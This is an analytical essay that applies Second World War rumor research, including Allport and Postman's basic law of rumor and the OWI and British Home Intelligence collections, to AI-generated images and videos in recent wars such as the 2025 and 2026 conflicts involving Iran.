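# What wartime rumor research predicts about AI-generated content in armed conflict

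## What did wartime rumor researchers study?

During the Second World War, psychologists and government officials in the United States and Britain collected thousands of the unconfirmed stories that civilians told each other about the fighting, the government and their neighbors. They hoped to learn what worried people and to stop the stories that damaged morale. The American psychologists Robert Knapp, Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used this material to explain why rumors spread. The best-known part of their explanation is the basic law of rumor, which states that the amount of rumor about a subject varies with the subject's importance multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence.

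Wars now also involve generated content, meaning images, video or audio made or substantially altered with generative AI (software that produces new pictures, sound or text on request). Much of it circulates in support of unconfirmed claims, so the older findings should apply to it in some form. How far they apply depends partly on what researchers collected in the 1940s and how they collected it.

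### Rumor and its relatives

In 1944 Knapp defined a rumor as "a proposition for belief of topical reference disseminated without official verification". A proposition for belief is something the speaker presents as fact, so jokes do not count. Topical reference means that the story concerns current people or events, which excludes old legends. A rumor also lacks confirmation from the authorities, but it may be true.

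Later scholars also accepted that a rumor may be true or false. The sociologist Jean-Noël Kapferer, whose work *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) discusses, held that a story is a rumor because its source is unofficial, whether or not it is accurate. Shibutani, in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, also allowed that an unverified report may turn out either way. He added that researchers used the word in two senses. Some meant a message that starts out accurate and becomes distorted as people repeat it, while others meant an explanation that people who are short of news piece together from what they have.

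The word "official" no longer works well in a definition of rumor. *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that even official accounts openly shared false content in the Iran war of 2026, so a government's confirmation is no longer strong evidence that a claim is true. A definition that fits both periods is "a claim about current events that people pass on and that no trusted source has confirmed."

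Misinformation, disinformation, and propaganda are easy to confuse with rumor. As Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips* (2020) explains the three terms, misinformation is any untrue story, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is untrue, and disinformation is an untrue story that someone spreads deliberately. Propaganda is an organized attempt to shape what an audience thinks and does for the propagandist's own ends, and it can be entirely true. The categories overlap. If a German station invents the sinking of an American troop ship, that is disinformation and part of a propaganda effort. If a listener in Boston believes the story and tells a coworker, who tells others, they are spreading misinformation in good faith. They are also spreading a rumor until the Navy or some other trusted source settles the matter.

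Hardly anyone in the 1940s would have used today's vocabulary of "misinformation". *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search for the word in a database of academic papers found 118 papers from 2011 and 3,380 from 2023. The growth took off after 2016, with research on social media. The change in vocabulary matters when comparing the periods because the older researchers collected unconfirmed stories, while modern fact-checkers mostly collect stories that have turned out to be false. A rumor that proved true would appear in the older collections but usually not in the modern ones.

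### The home front

The United States entered the war after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. In a 1945 paper reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Allport and Postman wrote that the attack disrupted ordinary life and news at the same moment and brought in "relatively mild" but unfamiliar censorship. The government held back casualty reports until it had notified next of kin. According to Hall's *New Collection Online*, an article on the US government's wartime rumor files, delays like this led people to suspect that they were not getting the truth. Newspapers could not report on a warship in an American harbor even though many people in the port could see it.

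Civilians also faced a draft and the rationing of sugar, tires and gasoline, which gave them plenty to resent. They got most of their news from newspapers and radio.

Fewer people listened to enemy radio than officials feared. Ruch and Young (1942), in *Penetration of Axis propaganda*, found that Americans seldom listened directly to Axis shortwave broadcasts, but that material from them reached people second-hand. Germany also ran the New British Broadcasting Station, which was based near Cologne but pretended to be a British station broadcasting from within Britain. British Ministry of Information staff noted that it was hard to receive, but that local newspapers tended to report what it had supposedly said about their town.

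### Three collections

The American work began with the Boston Herald's "Rumor Clinic" column. Smithsonian magazine's *World War II 'Rumor Clinics' Helped America Battle Wild Gossip* recounts that Frances Sweeney, a Boston activist, took her worries about antisemitic and defeatist talk to the paper in February 1942, and the column started that March. Rumor clinics were columns or local groups that collected rumors from the public and printed refutations. Allport advised the Herald's clinic, and Knapp helped edit it. Readers mailed in rumors, and volunteer "rumor wardens" listened for them in places such as hair salons and cafes.

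The editors accepted only signed letters, and by the third week they had more rumors than they could analyze, according to a journal article quoted in Mind Hacks' *The World War Two rumour labs* (2010). Knapp told The Harvard Crimson, for *Faculty Members Edit Rumor Clinic*, that he and his colleagues avoided stories about the Army, the Navy and other secret matters. They had "scores of tales" about the liner Queen Mary, then a troop ship, but followed up none of them.

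Knapp, Allport and Postman based their best-known figures on a set of about 1,000 rumors that overlaps with this mailbag but is wider. Knapp also gathered rumors with the help of mass-circulation magazines, including the American Mercury. Allport and Postman described the thousand as coming from all parts of the country in 1942, so the name "Boston collection" is slightly inaccurate.

The largest American collection belonged to the Office of War Information (OWI), a government agency created on 13 June 1942. Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, 'Rumor Clinics' Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip* says that officials had proposed the rumor project that January, which would explain how the OWI could report by February 1943 on 11 months of collecting. Its analysis of 4,500 rumors, sorted into five classes, survives in a British copy, the Ministry of Information's *Rumours in Wartime* (1943).

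The Library of Congress' *The World War II Rumor Project Collection* (1995), a guide to the surviving files, describes how researchers collected the rumors. Field representatives of federal agencies recruited "correspondents" whose jobs exposed them to talk, such as dentists, beauty shop operators, policemen and librarians. The correspondents wrote down what they heard, and the field representatives forwarded it to Eugene Horowitz at the OWI. Horowitz and a colleague, William Webber, arranged the reports by state and subject. The lists that Hall quotes give a place for each rumor but no name. One entry from Indiana records someone asking why the government will not tell people about the Aleutian Islands and adding, "Our losses have been terrific."

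Teachers also contributed rumors, jokes and sayings from high school and college students. Some teachers first removed items to "show the best of their pupils". The OWI's staff removed items too, and one folder in the archive is labeled "Discards as non-rumor".

The Library of Congress' *World War II's "Rumor Control" Project* (2021) describes a planning document that cautioned against letting people feel "that a Gestapo is being organized". An editor marked "Gestapo" and wrote beside it "can't say in a govt. document". The size of the collection is uncertain. History News Network gives more than 5,000 rumors for 1942 alone, in three categories. The two counts may cover different sets of reports.

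In Britain, Home Intelligence, a division of the Ministry of Information, studied public opinion in general and recorded rumors as part of that work. Its staff wrote daily reports from 18 May to 26 September 1940 and weekly ones from 9 October 1940 to 27 December 1944, according to the *User Guide* to MOI Digital's online edition. Several of the early daily reports list rumors one by one. The report for 21 May 1940 includes a story that "Haw Haw", the British nickname for Germany's English-language broadcaster, was sending code words to enemy sympathizers over the air. The 6 June report includes the heading "Today's rumours" (Ministry of Information, 1940).

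By April 1942, according to the Ministry of Information's *How the Weekly Report Is Made*, an intelligence officer in each region kept a panel of 200 to 400 volunteers who met many people at work, such as doctors, parsons, shopkeepers and pub landlords. Recruiting each volunteer usually took an interview of at least an hour. Each week the officer questioned some of the panel, avoiding leading questions, and aimed for at least 30 reports. Across 13 regions, that implies a national target of roughly 390 or more reports a week.

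The London staff checked the regional reports against each other and against material from the postal censors, and dropped any statement that lacked substantial evidence. This is a sensible way to summarize opinion, but a rumor that only one town was telling would tend to disappear.

### What the collections cannot show

An entry in these files is decent evidence that somebody told the story, but little evidence of how many people did. Allport and Postman reported that 66 percent of their thousand rumors expressed hostility towards some group on the American side, but that is a share of the rumors collected. A story that half of Chicago had heard could count the same as one that a single correspondent overheard in a barber shop. The collection also depended on who wrote in and what the collectors thought worth keeping. The British did not attempt a count. Home Intelligence had to finish each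 weekly report within 48 hours, and its staff said this ruled out any exact numerical method.

A better method was to survey a sample of people instead of collecting stories, because a survey can estimate how many people have encountered a story. Ruch and Young interviewed 400 people in New York and 400 in Boston, showed each of them five statements, four of which came from Axis broadcasts, and asked whether they had come across each one in the past few weeks. The British government's Wartime Social Survey also used representative samples, though mostly to study subjects that other departments had asked about.

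What people believed is even harder to establish. Someone who mailed a story to a column that refuted rumors may already have doubted it, and Shibutani pointed out that bored people pass on rumors for entertainment without believing them. People may also have hidden what they did believe. The historian Jo Fox, writing on British reactions to Haw-Haw, suggests that patriotism may have kept listeners from admitting how much the broadcasts disturbed them. She also cites a warning from Tom Harrisson of the research organization Mass-Observation that Home Intelligence reports and similar sources often reveal only part of the national mood.

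The wartime writers mostly asserted that rumors caused harm. The OWI stated that hate rumors "unquestionably" undermined unity, but its analysis did not measure what people did after hearing one. The writers' fear was reasonable, but modern writers who cite the wartime work as proof that rumors damaged the war effort are relying on a claim the collectors never tested.

### Generated content and recycled footage

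Wartime rumors spread mainly by word of mouth, but claims on social media often come with a picture, which can be false in two different ways.

Recycled footage is real pictures or video game clips that someone presents as showing a different, current event. According to the Reuters Institute, much of the misleading material early in the Israel–Hamas war was recycled footage. Generated content shows something that no camera recorded. During the Iran war, the state-linked Tehran Times posted AI-generated satellite images of "an American radar in Qatar" that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post drew almost a million views.

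An investigator can prove that a clip is recycled by finding an earlier copy. A wholly generated image has no original, so the investigator must argue from mistakes in the picture, the geography or traces that the software left in the file. Generators also let people produce a clip to fit their story instead of having to find one.

In both cases the rumor is the claim, usually made in the caption, and the picture is offered as evidence for it. Some generated content involves no rumor. For example, the Lego-style animations that Iran's side circulated in 2026 are propaganda that nobody could mistake for a record of an event.

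### The recent wars

Five conflicts supply the modern evidence.

| War | Began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | Russia launched a full-scale invasion, nine months before the release of ChatGPT |
| Sudan | 15 April 2023 | The army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, began fighting each other |
| Gaza | 7 October 2023 | Hamas attacked Israel, and Israel went to war in Gaza |
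| Israel–Iran war | 13 June 2025 | The two states exchanged air and missile strikes for 12 days |
| Iran war | 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel went to war with Iran; a US strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than a hundred pupils |

The Reuters Institute interviewed investigators about the Iran war in about April 2026, while the conflict was still current. The institute judged that this may be the first war in which generative AI played a key part in the struggle over information. It based this judgment on the experience of people who verify images for a living, not on a count.

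Several kinds of counts exist for recent wars. Journalists and fact-checkers keep tallies of the fakes they identify. X publishes the records of its Community Notes, which are user-written corrections that appear under a post only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Academics classify samples of comments under war posts, and pollsters ask people what they have seen and what they believed.

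Most of this is more exact than anything Horowitz received. A post survives word for word, with its picture, the time of posting and often the number of views, whereas OWI correspondents had to report conversations from memory. But view counts, such as the radar post's million, do not show how many people thought a post was real.

Selection still affects the evidence, too. Fact-checkers choose which posts to examine, and a Community Note exists only where a user has written one. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights organization that analyzes suspect footage, told the Reuters Institute that her team had received an unprecedented number of requests for forensic checks. This is useful evidence, but like the mail at the Boston Herald, it covers only what people chose to send in.

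Modern researchers can easily collect public posts, but they mostly can't get records of private messages or of the face-to-face conversations that the dentists and beauty shop operators were well placed to hear.

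## Why do rumors multiply in war, and does that explain the flood of AI images?

War raises both quantities in the basic law of rumor. People care more about what is happening, because their own lives or their relatives' may depend on it, and they know less, because armies hide information and fighting keeps reporters away. This explains much of the rumor in 1942 and why false pictures appear soon after a war starts. It doesn't explain why AI-generated content was rare in the first weeks of the Gaza war in 2023 but common in the first weeks of the Iran war in 2026, since people cared a great deal and knew very little in both.

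### Importance times ambiguity

In symbols, the law is R ≈ i × a, where R is the amount of rumor, i is importance and a is ambiguity.

Suppose people in a town near the front rate the importance of the fighting at 8 out of 10, and the news they get is patchy, so ambiguity is 5. Importance times ambiguity is 40. If the authorities cut off the news and ambiguity rises to 10, the product doubles to 80. If a broadcaster the town trusts starts reporting every evening and ambiguity falls to 1, the product is 8, although people care about the fighting as much as before.

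These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, because no scale exists for scoring a battle. Shibutani wrote in *Rumor* that no one had demonstrated the exact relationship, though he accepted that the formula includes the important variables.

Why multiply the two quantities instead of adding them? The table shows what happens under each rule.

| Situation | Importance | Ambiguity | Multiplied | Added |
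|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby battle, patchy news | 8 | 5 | 40 | 13 |
| Nearby battle, news blackout | 8 | 10 | 80 | 18 |
| Nearby battle, trusted nightly reports | 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Obscure matter that nobody cares about | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, so it predicts no rumor when either is zero. If the two were added instead, an obscure matter that nobody cared about could produce more rumor than a nearby battle with good news coverage, which makes no sense. Multiplying also means that a lack of news produces much more rumor when people care about the subject. Raising ambiguity from 5 to 10 adds 40 to the total when importance is 8, but only 5 when importance is 1.

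Allport and Postman used Pearl Harbor as their model case. In the paper Schramm reprints, they wrote that importance and ambiguity were both "at a maximum" after the attack. Nearly everyone was potentially in danger, and nobody seemed sure how bad the damage was, why the attack had happened or what would follow. People told each other that Japan had wiped out the fleet and taken Hawaii, and that Washington did not dare admit the losses.

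Allport and Postman also described three ways in which a subject becomes ambiguous. There may be no authentic news, as when troops are cut off from their own side. People may receive conflicting reports and have no reason to trust one over another. Or they may doubt that the government's official account is candid, as they did after Pearl Harbor. A person with many conflicting reports can therefore be as uncertain as a person with none, which matters a lot for AI-generated content.

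They had one piece of evidence on what happens when an authority tries to reduce ambiguity. On 20 February 1942 they asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated, and 68 percent thought so. Three days later President Roosevelt broadcast a speech denying the rumors. On 25 February they asked an equivalent group the same question. About two thirds of the students who had missed the speech still thought the losses were greater, compared with about 44 percent of those who had heard or read it.

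The result is consistent with the law, but the students chose whether to listen, and those who did may already have trusted the President more. The survey also measured belief, while the law is about how much people talk.

### Where the law came from and how it fared in tests

Allport and Postman adapted the formula from work that the psychologist Douglas McGregor published in 1938 on what influences people's predictions. Popular accounts tie it to the wartime rumor collections instead. Behavioral Scientist, for instance, says they created it after analyzing 1,100 wartime rumors. The collections couldn't have yielded the formula, because the people who sent in rumors did not record how important the subject was to the teller or how much the teller knew about it.

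The law began as a plausible guess, and the tests came later. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, tested it at a girls' school. The principal abruptly removed four students from their classroom, and the experimenters planted a rumor that the removals had to do with some missing examinations. Confusion was widespread, but the girls passed on the planted rumor far more, and came up with far more new rumors, when the matter was important than when it was relatively unimportant.

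The experiment is good evidence that importance matters, since the experimenters arranged the event themselves. It is weaker evidence that importance and ambiguity multiply rather than add, because when ambiguity is high, raising importance should increase rumor either way. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to test whether importance still mattered once everybody knew why the girls had left.

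Another case in Shibutani's entry favors the importance term. In 1948 Leon Festinger and his associates traced a housing-project rumor that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. The rumor had reached 62 percent of residents with children aged one to five and 28 percent of the others. Parents of small children probably also talk to each other more, so some of the gap may reflect who knew whom.

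Later studies gave weaker support to the importance term. Steele, Smith and McBroom (1999) reviewed the research in *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications* and found conflicting results. Some researchers had even found that people were more inclined to pass on rumors they considered unimportant. One explanation is that people who spread an important story risk their listeners' resentment if it turns out to be false. The evidence for the ambiguity term was stronger, as people pass on more rumors when a situation is more uncertain.

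(The resentment explanation has an awkward consequence for the present. Someone who posts to strangers under an invented name has much less to lose than someone who tells a neighbor, so whatever restraint this produced in 1942 is probably weaker on X.)

In 1953 another psychologist, Chorus, proposed dividing by the critical sense of the people who hear the story, so that R ≈ i × a × 1/c. In the example of the town with patchy news, doubling the critical sense from 1 to 2 would cut the total from 40 to 20. The change seems sensible, but it gave researchers another quantity that was hard to measure.

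Anxiety was the most influential addition to rumor theory. In *Anxiety and Rumor*, Anthony (1973) used scores on a standard questionnaire about chronic anxiety to sort people into four groups of eight. She told one member of each group a rumor about an issue that mattered to the group. The anxious groups passed the rumor on more often than the calm ones. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of importance, so importance does not seem to explain the result. But four groups is a tiny sample, and an anxious temperament is not the same as the anxiety a usually calm person feels when their city is bombed.

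The psychologist Ralph Rosnow combined these results into four factors: importance, uncertainty, anxiety and belief in the rumor. According to Steele and his coauthors, the effect of belief depends on anxiety. Very anxious people pass on a rumor whether or not it seems true, and people with little anxiety pass it on without examining it. Only moderately anxious people weigh whether the rumor is true and whether repeating it is worth the risk.

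Spiro and Starbird (2023), in *Rumors Have Rules*, built a framework for judging which online rumors pose a threat. It still uses Allport and Postman's two factors, uncertainty and significance, and adds others, including how novel the story is, how much emotion it carries and where in a social network it starts. Allport and Postman's law seems to me useful for naming two conditions that usually matter, but not for calculating anything.

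### News that people make for themselves

Shibutani attributed rumors to a shortage of news. People always want some news, and in a crisis they want much more. When they want more than newspapers, broadcasters and officials provide, they pool what they know and settle on the account that seems most plausible. He called the result "improvised news". Censorship makes rumor worse by cutting the supply of news, as does an earthquake that brings down the telephone lines. Once a matter is settled, demand for news about it falls and so do the rumors.

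He had seen this happen in the camp where the United States interned him with other Japanese Americans, and the experience influenced his later book on rumors, according to *War and the latent public*.

The same article describes a Japanese sociologist, Shimizu Ikutarō, who reached a similar view in 1937. In February 1936 rebel officers had occupied central Tokyo for four days, the government had imposed a news blackout, and rumors had multiplied. Shimizu argued that modern people use the news media almost as an extra sense organ, and he compared their need for information in a blackout to starvation. He doubted that education would end rumor, because educated people rely on the news more and so miss it more when it stops.

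Nishigaya Tōru, a Tokyo prosecutor, drew on Shimizu's book in a 1938 report for the Home Ministry. By then the military police had processed 659 rumor cases involving 789 people. Nishigaya warned that too much media control and repression of speech would only create better conditions for rumor. He had no comparison to prove this, but as a prosecutor he was unlikely to be biased against prosecution.

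Shibutani's account and the basic law lead to the same predictions about rumor in a modern war. It should surge when the fighting starts, be heaviest where reliable news is scarcest, and die down as facts arrive.

### The first weeks of the Iran war

EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that by 4 March 2026, the fifth day of the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the conflict "might have already broken the record" for viral AI-generated images and videos. He debunks such material every day, but this was his judgment, and he had no count from earlier wars for comparison.

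In a New York Times article of 13 March, Stuart Thompson and Alexander Cardia identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks of this war (excerpted in Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution*, 2026). The items showed explosions that never happened, ruined streets that were never attacked and protests by soldiers who do not exist. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, the reporters found them on platforms including X, TikTok and Facebook, where they reached millions of people.

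The reporters counted 110 different items in two weeks, or about eight a day. They counted each clip once, however many accounts reposted it. The figure is a minimum because they could count only the fakes they found and recognized, and it doesn't show what share of war content was fake. There is no matching count for the two weeks before the war, so the figure alone can't show that fakes surged when the war began.

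The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) has data for a longer period. It searched the public records of X's Community Notes, which include notes that were never shown, for terms related to AI. Since the start of the war, users had written more than 5,000 notes containing such a term, and the volume had reached its highest point since generative tools became widely available. These notes rose from 1.5 percent of all notes around the 2024 US election to 7 to 8 percent in early 2026.

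The two figures imply that users wrote between 62,000 and 72,000 notes during the war period that Brookings studied. More than nine in ten of those notes did not mention AI.

Brookings' method measures how often people suspect or discuss AI, not how often someone used it. Brookings cautions that some of these notes probably dismiss real footage as AI-generated. The search terms are also broad. They include product names such as "Gemini" and "Claude", as well as "bot" and "bots", so a note that calls an account automated would count even if the post were a real photograph. A note that defends a picture as "not AI" would also count. None of the terms refers to Iran, so the 5,000 notes presumably include some about celebrities and domestic politics.

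The war in Sudan offers a small example of the same problem. The title of *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on that war, distinguishes perceived deepfakes from actual ones, which a keyword count lumps together. The paper cites a post by Mubarak Ardol that reads, "This image seems AI-generated, no?" A search for AI terms would pick up his question whether or not the image was AI-generated.

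Still, the broad terms can't easily explain a fivefold rise, because they would have caught the same kinds of stray notes in 2024. Either AI-generated content or suspicion of it grew a great deal, and the New York Times count makes it likely that both did.

It is less clear whether the war caused the growth. Notes mentioning AI had already been rising steadily, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and after violence connected to immigration enforcement in Minnesota. Those events were important and confusing, so the surges fit the basic law. The steady rise does not, since nothing suggests that events became five times more important or ambiguous between late 2024 and early 2026.

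### Gaza in 2023 and Iran in 2025

The comparison with Gaza shows the same difficulty more clearly. False claims flooded social media after the Hamas attack, as the law predicts. But most of the pictures were recycled footage, and generated content made up only a small fraction of the misleading material in the early days, according to Brookings. The law explains the amount of false material in 2023 and 2026, but not why the type of material changed.

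The change was gradual. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab told Michigan Public (2025) that much of the early AI material came from Israeli public diplomacy meant to justify strikes on Gaza. Iran began to saturate social media with generated war content in 2024, when it first exchanged fire with Israel. By June 2025, Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, thought the information environment was potentially the worst she had seen in two years.

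The June 2025 war also provides the best evidence for the prediction about scarce news. When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June, the Iranian fact-checking organization Factnameh, which works from Canada, expected old pictures to circulate as usual. Its staff write in *The First AI War* that they found none. Residents had posted so much graphic, authentic footage that "there was no vacuum to fill".

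Within a day Iran had fired missiles at Israel, and a large amount of AI-generated content appeared showing the center of Tel Aviv in ruins, craters in Israeli cities and downed F-35 fighter jets. So in the same week of the war, there were many false pictures of events that people had not filmed thoroughly, but almost none of the event that they had.

This is only one organization's observation, but it suggests that some of the demand in June 2025 came from people who had the news and wanted different news, whereas Shibutani's theory concerns people who lack news. Viewers who hoped for an Iranian victory wanted pictures of things that had not happened, such as the wreck of an F-35 that Iran had not shot down, and more news from Israel could not have supplied them.

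Real evidence became scarcer in 2026. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution pictures of all of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases from four days to two weeks. Its competitor Vantor blocked pictures of American and allied bases. The companies told the Washington Post that no government had ordered these restrictions. The Tehran Times' fake satellite picture of the radar in Qatar fits the pattern well, because outsiders had few recent real pictures to check it against.

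Dubai fits this pattern too. The United Arab Emirates strictly limits what people may publish, and some well-known Germans there said they had deleted posts because they weren't sure what was allowed. Meanwhile, a generated video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa circulated alongside real videos of smoke near the tower, and for a while viewers abroad could not easily tell them apart.

These cases agree with the prediction, but nobody chose them to test it. A proper test would compare the number of false images of each place with how freely people could report from there. I know of no such count, and Tehran in June 2025 is the only case here in which good coverage clearly came first and fakes did not follow.

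The evidence that rumor declines as facts arrive is even thinner. Allport and Postman wrote that rumors subsided as Americans gained confidence in their news services, but they gave no figures. The New York Times count stops after two weeks, and the Brookings series shows no fall. The F-35 story also fits poorly, because Iranian officials and state media repeated it for weeks. State television withdrew it on 10 July, more than two weeks after the war ended, and blamed it on a "Zionist psychological operation". Facts reduce ambiguity only for people who accept the source. In 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, and the United States said the attack had failed. Each side's supporters had an official account to believe, but AI-generated pictures of the burning ship still spread.

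### What it costs to make a fake, and what it pays

The law has terms for the audience but none for the producer. This was reasonable in 1942, when anyone could start a rumor for free, so the amount in circulation depended on how many people wanted to talk.

In *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, Dale recalled for CNN that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people posted crude photoshopped images and mislabeled clips from films, video games and earlier events. At the time, anyone who wanted a convincing video of a particular building exploding had to find one or have the skill to make one. By 2026, easy-to-use tools could produce one on request for little or no money.

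Suppose a convincing video of a missile strike takes a skilled editor two days to make and earns $20. Almost nobody would make it for the money. If the same video takes five minutes, $20 is a good return, and one person could make dozens in a day. The number of fakes would go from almost none to as many as the audience will watch, even though importance and ambiguity are the same in both cases.

X shares revenue with users according to the number of impressions their posts generate, although it has announced penalties for undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict. In Allport and Postman's account, the reward for telling a rumor was emotional, because sharing a frightening story made the teller feel less alone with the fear. Someone who earns money from impressions needs other people to see the post, but does not need to be frightened, believe the story or have any stake in the war.

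Allport and Postman's basic law of rumor still applies when people post for money, because they go where the audience is, and importance and ambiguity determine where that is. A war that frightens millions of people who can't find out what is happening gives them a huge audience. Cheap tools and payment probably make producers respond to these conditions faster and in greater numbers.

Governments differ from other producers because they may want confusion itself. Brookings mentions a report that traced a coordinated campaign to the Iranian regime through identical videos and captions and synchronized posting times. Both sides had already used AI in propaganda and covert operations during the 12-day war of 2025, as Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon (2025) reported in the New York Times. Allport and Postman knew about enemy propaganda, but their formula treats ambiguity as a condition people face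 and has no term for someone trying to increase it.

*Misleading Ourselves* tries to fill this gap with a study of about 1,000 tweets on ten rumors from the American elections of 2020 and 2022. It concludes that disinformation works mainly by giving people a broad story in advance, such as that the other party steals elections, which they then use to interpret confusing events. In 2020 some voters took ink bleeding through their ballots as proof of fraud, and in 2022 others took faulty counting machines the same way. The evidence comes from elections and from tweets that the researchers selected, so the conclusion may not apply to war.

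### Do more fakes mean more belief?

There is a good case that demand, more than supply, limits how many false images spread in war, and that easily made fakes change less than they seem to. People who wanted false pictures in 2023 had no trouble getting them. If every video generator stopped working tomorrow, the same accounts would post the same claims with old explosions from Syria or clips from a video game. On this view, generated content mostly replaces recycled footage. The Community Notes figures are consistent with this, since notes on the great majority of disputed posts in early 2026 still did not mention AI.

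Shibutani also observed that propagandists have sometimes made extravagant claims for their rumor campaigns without independent evidence. People alter a planted story as they discuss it, until it fits what the group already found plausible. A fake that nobody is inclined to believe will not spread, however easy it was to make. The people Factnameh saw gleefully sharing a picture of a half-buried F-35, absurdly out of proportion, were supporters of the Islamic Republic, so the picture probably did not convert them.

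Viewing time is also limited. Someone who watches war videos for an hour a day sees an hour's worth whether there are a hundred fakes or a hundred thousand, so past a certain point, additional fakes mainly take viewing time from other fakes. Despite fears about the many elections held in 2024, Brookings judged that generated content was present but did not derail the voting.

I think this argument holds for committed partisans but is weaker for everybody else. In the 1948 housing project, the rumor reached mostly the people it concerned, whereas social media algorithms put war videos in front of people who never asked about the war. Brooking told the Reuters Institute that no platform today lets people discover content solely through whom they follow or what interests they state. Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded the investigative outlet Indicator, told the same interviewer that the Iran war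 "doesn't really matter that much" to most people, and that generated content sticks in the back of their minds as they scroll past.

For these viewers importance is close to zero, so the law implies almost no rumor. They may pass nothing on, but they still see the pictures, and the law doesn't cover the effects of seeing them. Steele and colleagues note that rumor researchers have found repeated exposure can make a story easier to accept, so supply could affect belief without any demand. Mantzarlis' remark is an expert's impression, and nobody quoted here measured what the scrollers remembered.

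View counts can't show whether the supply of generated videos affects what people believe, since they also include people who laughed or clicked to object. To isolate the effect of supply, a researcher would need to show the same claim to two similar groups, one with a generated video and one without, and ask a few days later what each believed.

The supply of fakes can also increase ambiguity, one of the terms in the law, and this may be its most important effect. Allport and Postman counted conflicting reports, none more credible than another, among the sources of ambiguity, and each convincing fake adds one. Even viewers who don't believe a fake may become less sure of the real pictures. Fakes also delay the facts that would reduce ambiguity. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that deepfakes had not fundamentally changed how his investigators work, but that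 the investigators took longer to establish what had happened. In the example of the town near the front, the trusted nightly report now arrives a few days late, which gives rumors more time to spread.

AI-generated images sometimes get into professional news coverage. Der Spiegel, the German news magazine, removed several pictures from its coverage of Iran because they were very likely AI-generated. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster WDR were also affected. An Iranian photographer admitted to supplying images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labeling them. Readers of these outlets had relied on professional news instead of on each other, as both Shibutani and Allport and Postman would have recommended.

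## What do wartime rumors say, and who starts them?

The basic law of rumor concerns only how much people talk. To study what they say, Knapp sorted rumors by the feeling they expressed. In 1942, most American rumors expressed hostility towards others on the American side. Knapp, Allport and the OWI also believed that Americans had started most of these rumors themselves, without help from Germany or Japan.

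These findings predict that generated content will reflect hopes, fears and hostilities that viewers already have, and that most of it will come from ordinary people on the viewers' own side. The first prediction holds fairly well in recent wars, except that hostility towards one's own side is much harder to find. The second mostly fails, because governments, soldiers and people who post for money make much of the material that investigators have traced.

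### Wedge, fear and wish rumors

Knapp's largest class was the wedge rumor, which expresses hostility towards a group on the teller's own side. In the paper that Schramm reprints, Allport and Postman gave as examples the rumors that the Army was wasting whole sides of beef, that Jews were evading the draft, and that the Russians were greasing their guns with butter the United States had sent as aid. A fear rumor expresses dread. When a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, people in New England turned the news into a story that a torpedo had sunk an American ship carrying thousands of nurses. A wish rumor expresses hope. Knapp told The Harvard Crimson about one from early in the war, that Hitler would die within a year.

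Of about 1,000 rumors from the summer of 1942, 65.9 percent were wedge rumors, 25.4 percent were fear rumors and 2 percent were wish rumors, according to Smithsonian magazine. The remaining 6.7 percent fit none of these classes.

One event could produce more than one class of rumor. After the Queen Mary made an unexpected visit to Boston, some people spread a fear rumor that the ship had sunk off the city with great loss of life. Others spread a wedge rumor that it carried no Jewish soldiers because the Army had exempted them all from overseas duty. Both groups knew only that a huge troop ship had come into port, and they filled in the rest from what they already worried about or resented.

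Sorting the rumors took some judgment. Although the rumor that Washington did not dare admit the losses at Pearl Harbor expresses both fear of Japan and distrust of the government, it could be counted in only one class. Such choices could change the balance between wedge and fear rumors, but they can't explain why there were so few wish rumors.

The mix of rumors also changed during the war. Knapp said that hopeful rumors were common at first, but that wedge rumors took over after the United States entered the war and suffered defeats. According to Allport and Postman, almost all the rumors just before the German and Japanese surrenders were about the fighting ending. Life magazine pointed out in October 1942 that rumors in the First World War had often been about enemy atrocities, whereas most of the new ones attacked the United States itself. The 65.9 percent figure describes one country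 in one bad summer, so the share is likely to be different in other wars.

Allport and Postman's explanation of why people told these stories is easier to apply to other wars. They thought that a rumor both explains a feeling and relieves it. A family whose son has gone to war wants someone to blame, and the story about Jews and the draft gives them someone. They believed that story faded because so many Jews were visibly enlisting. When meat ran short, people said instead that Jews ran the black market, so the same hostility was now attached to a new grievance. Allport and Postman did not measure how people felt before and after telling a rumor, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the order in which the stories appeared.

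### The OWI's five classes

Three of the OWI's five classes, as the Ministry of Information's copy describes them, are Knapp's under other names.

| OWI class | Knapp's class | What the stories contained | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Wedge | Hostility towards groups other than the enemy | The greatest number |
| Anxiety | Fear | Unfounded reports of Allied disasters or overwhelming enemy strength | No figure |
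| Escape | Wish | Wishful thinking about the progress or length of the war | No figure |
| Supernatural | None | Prophecies of disaster or miracles | A few |
| Curiosity | None | Amusing tidbits and supposed news | A substantial number |

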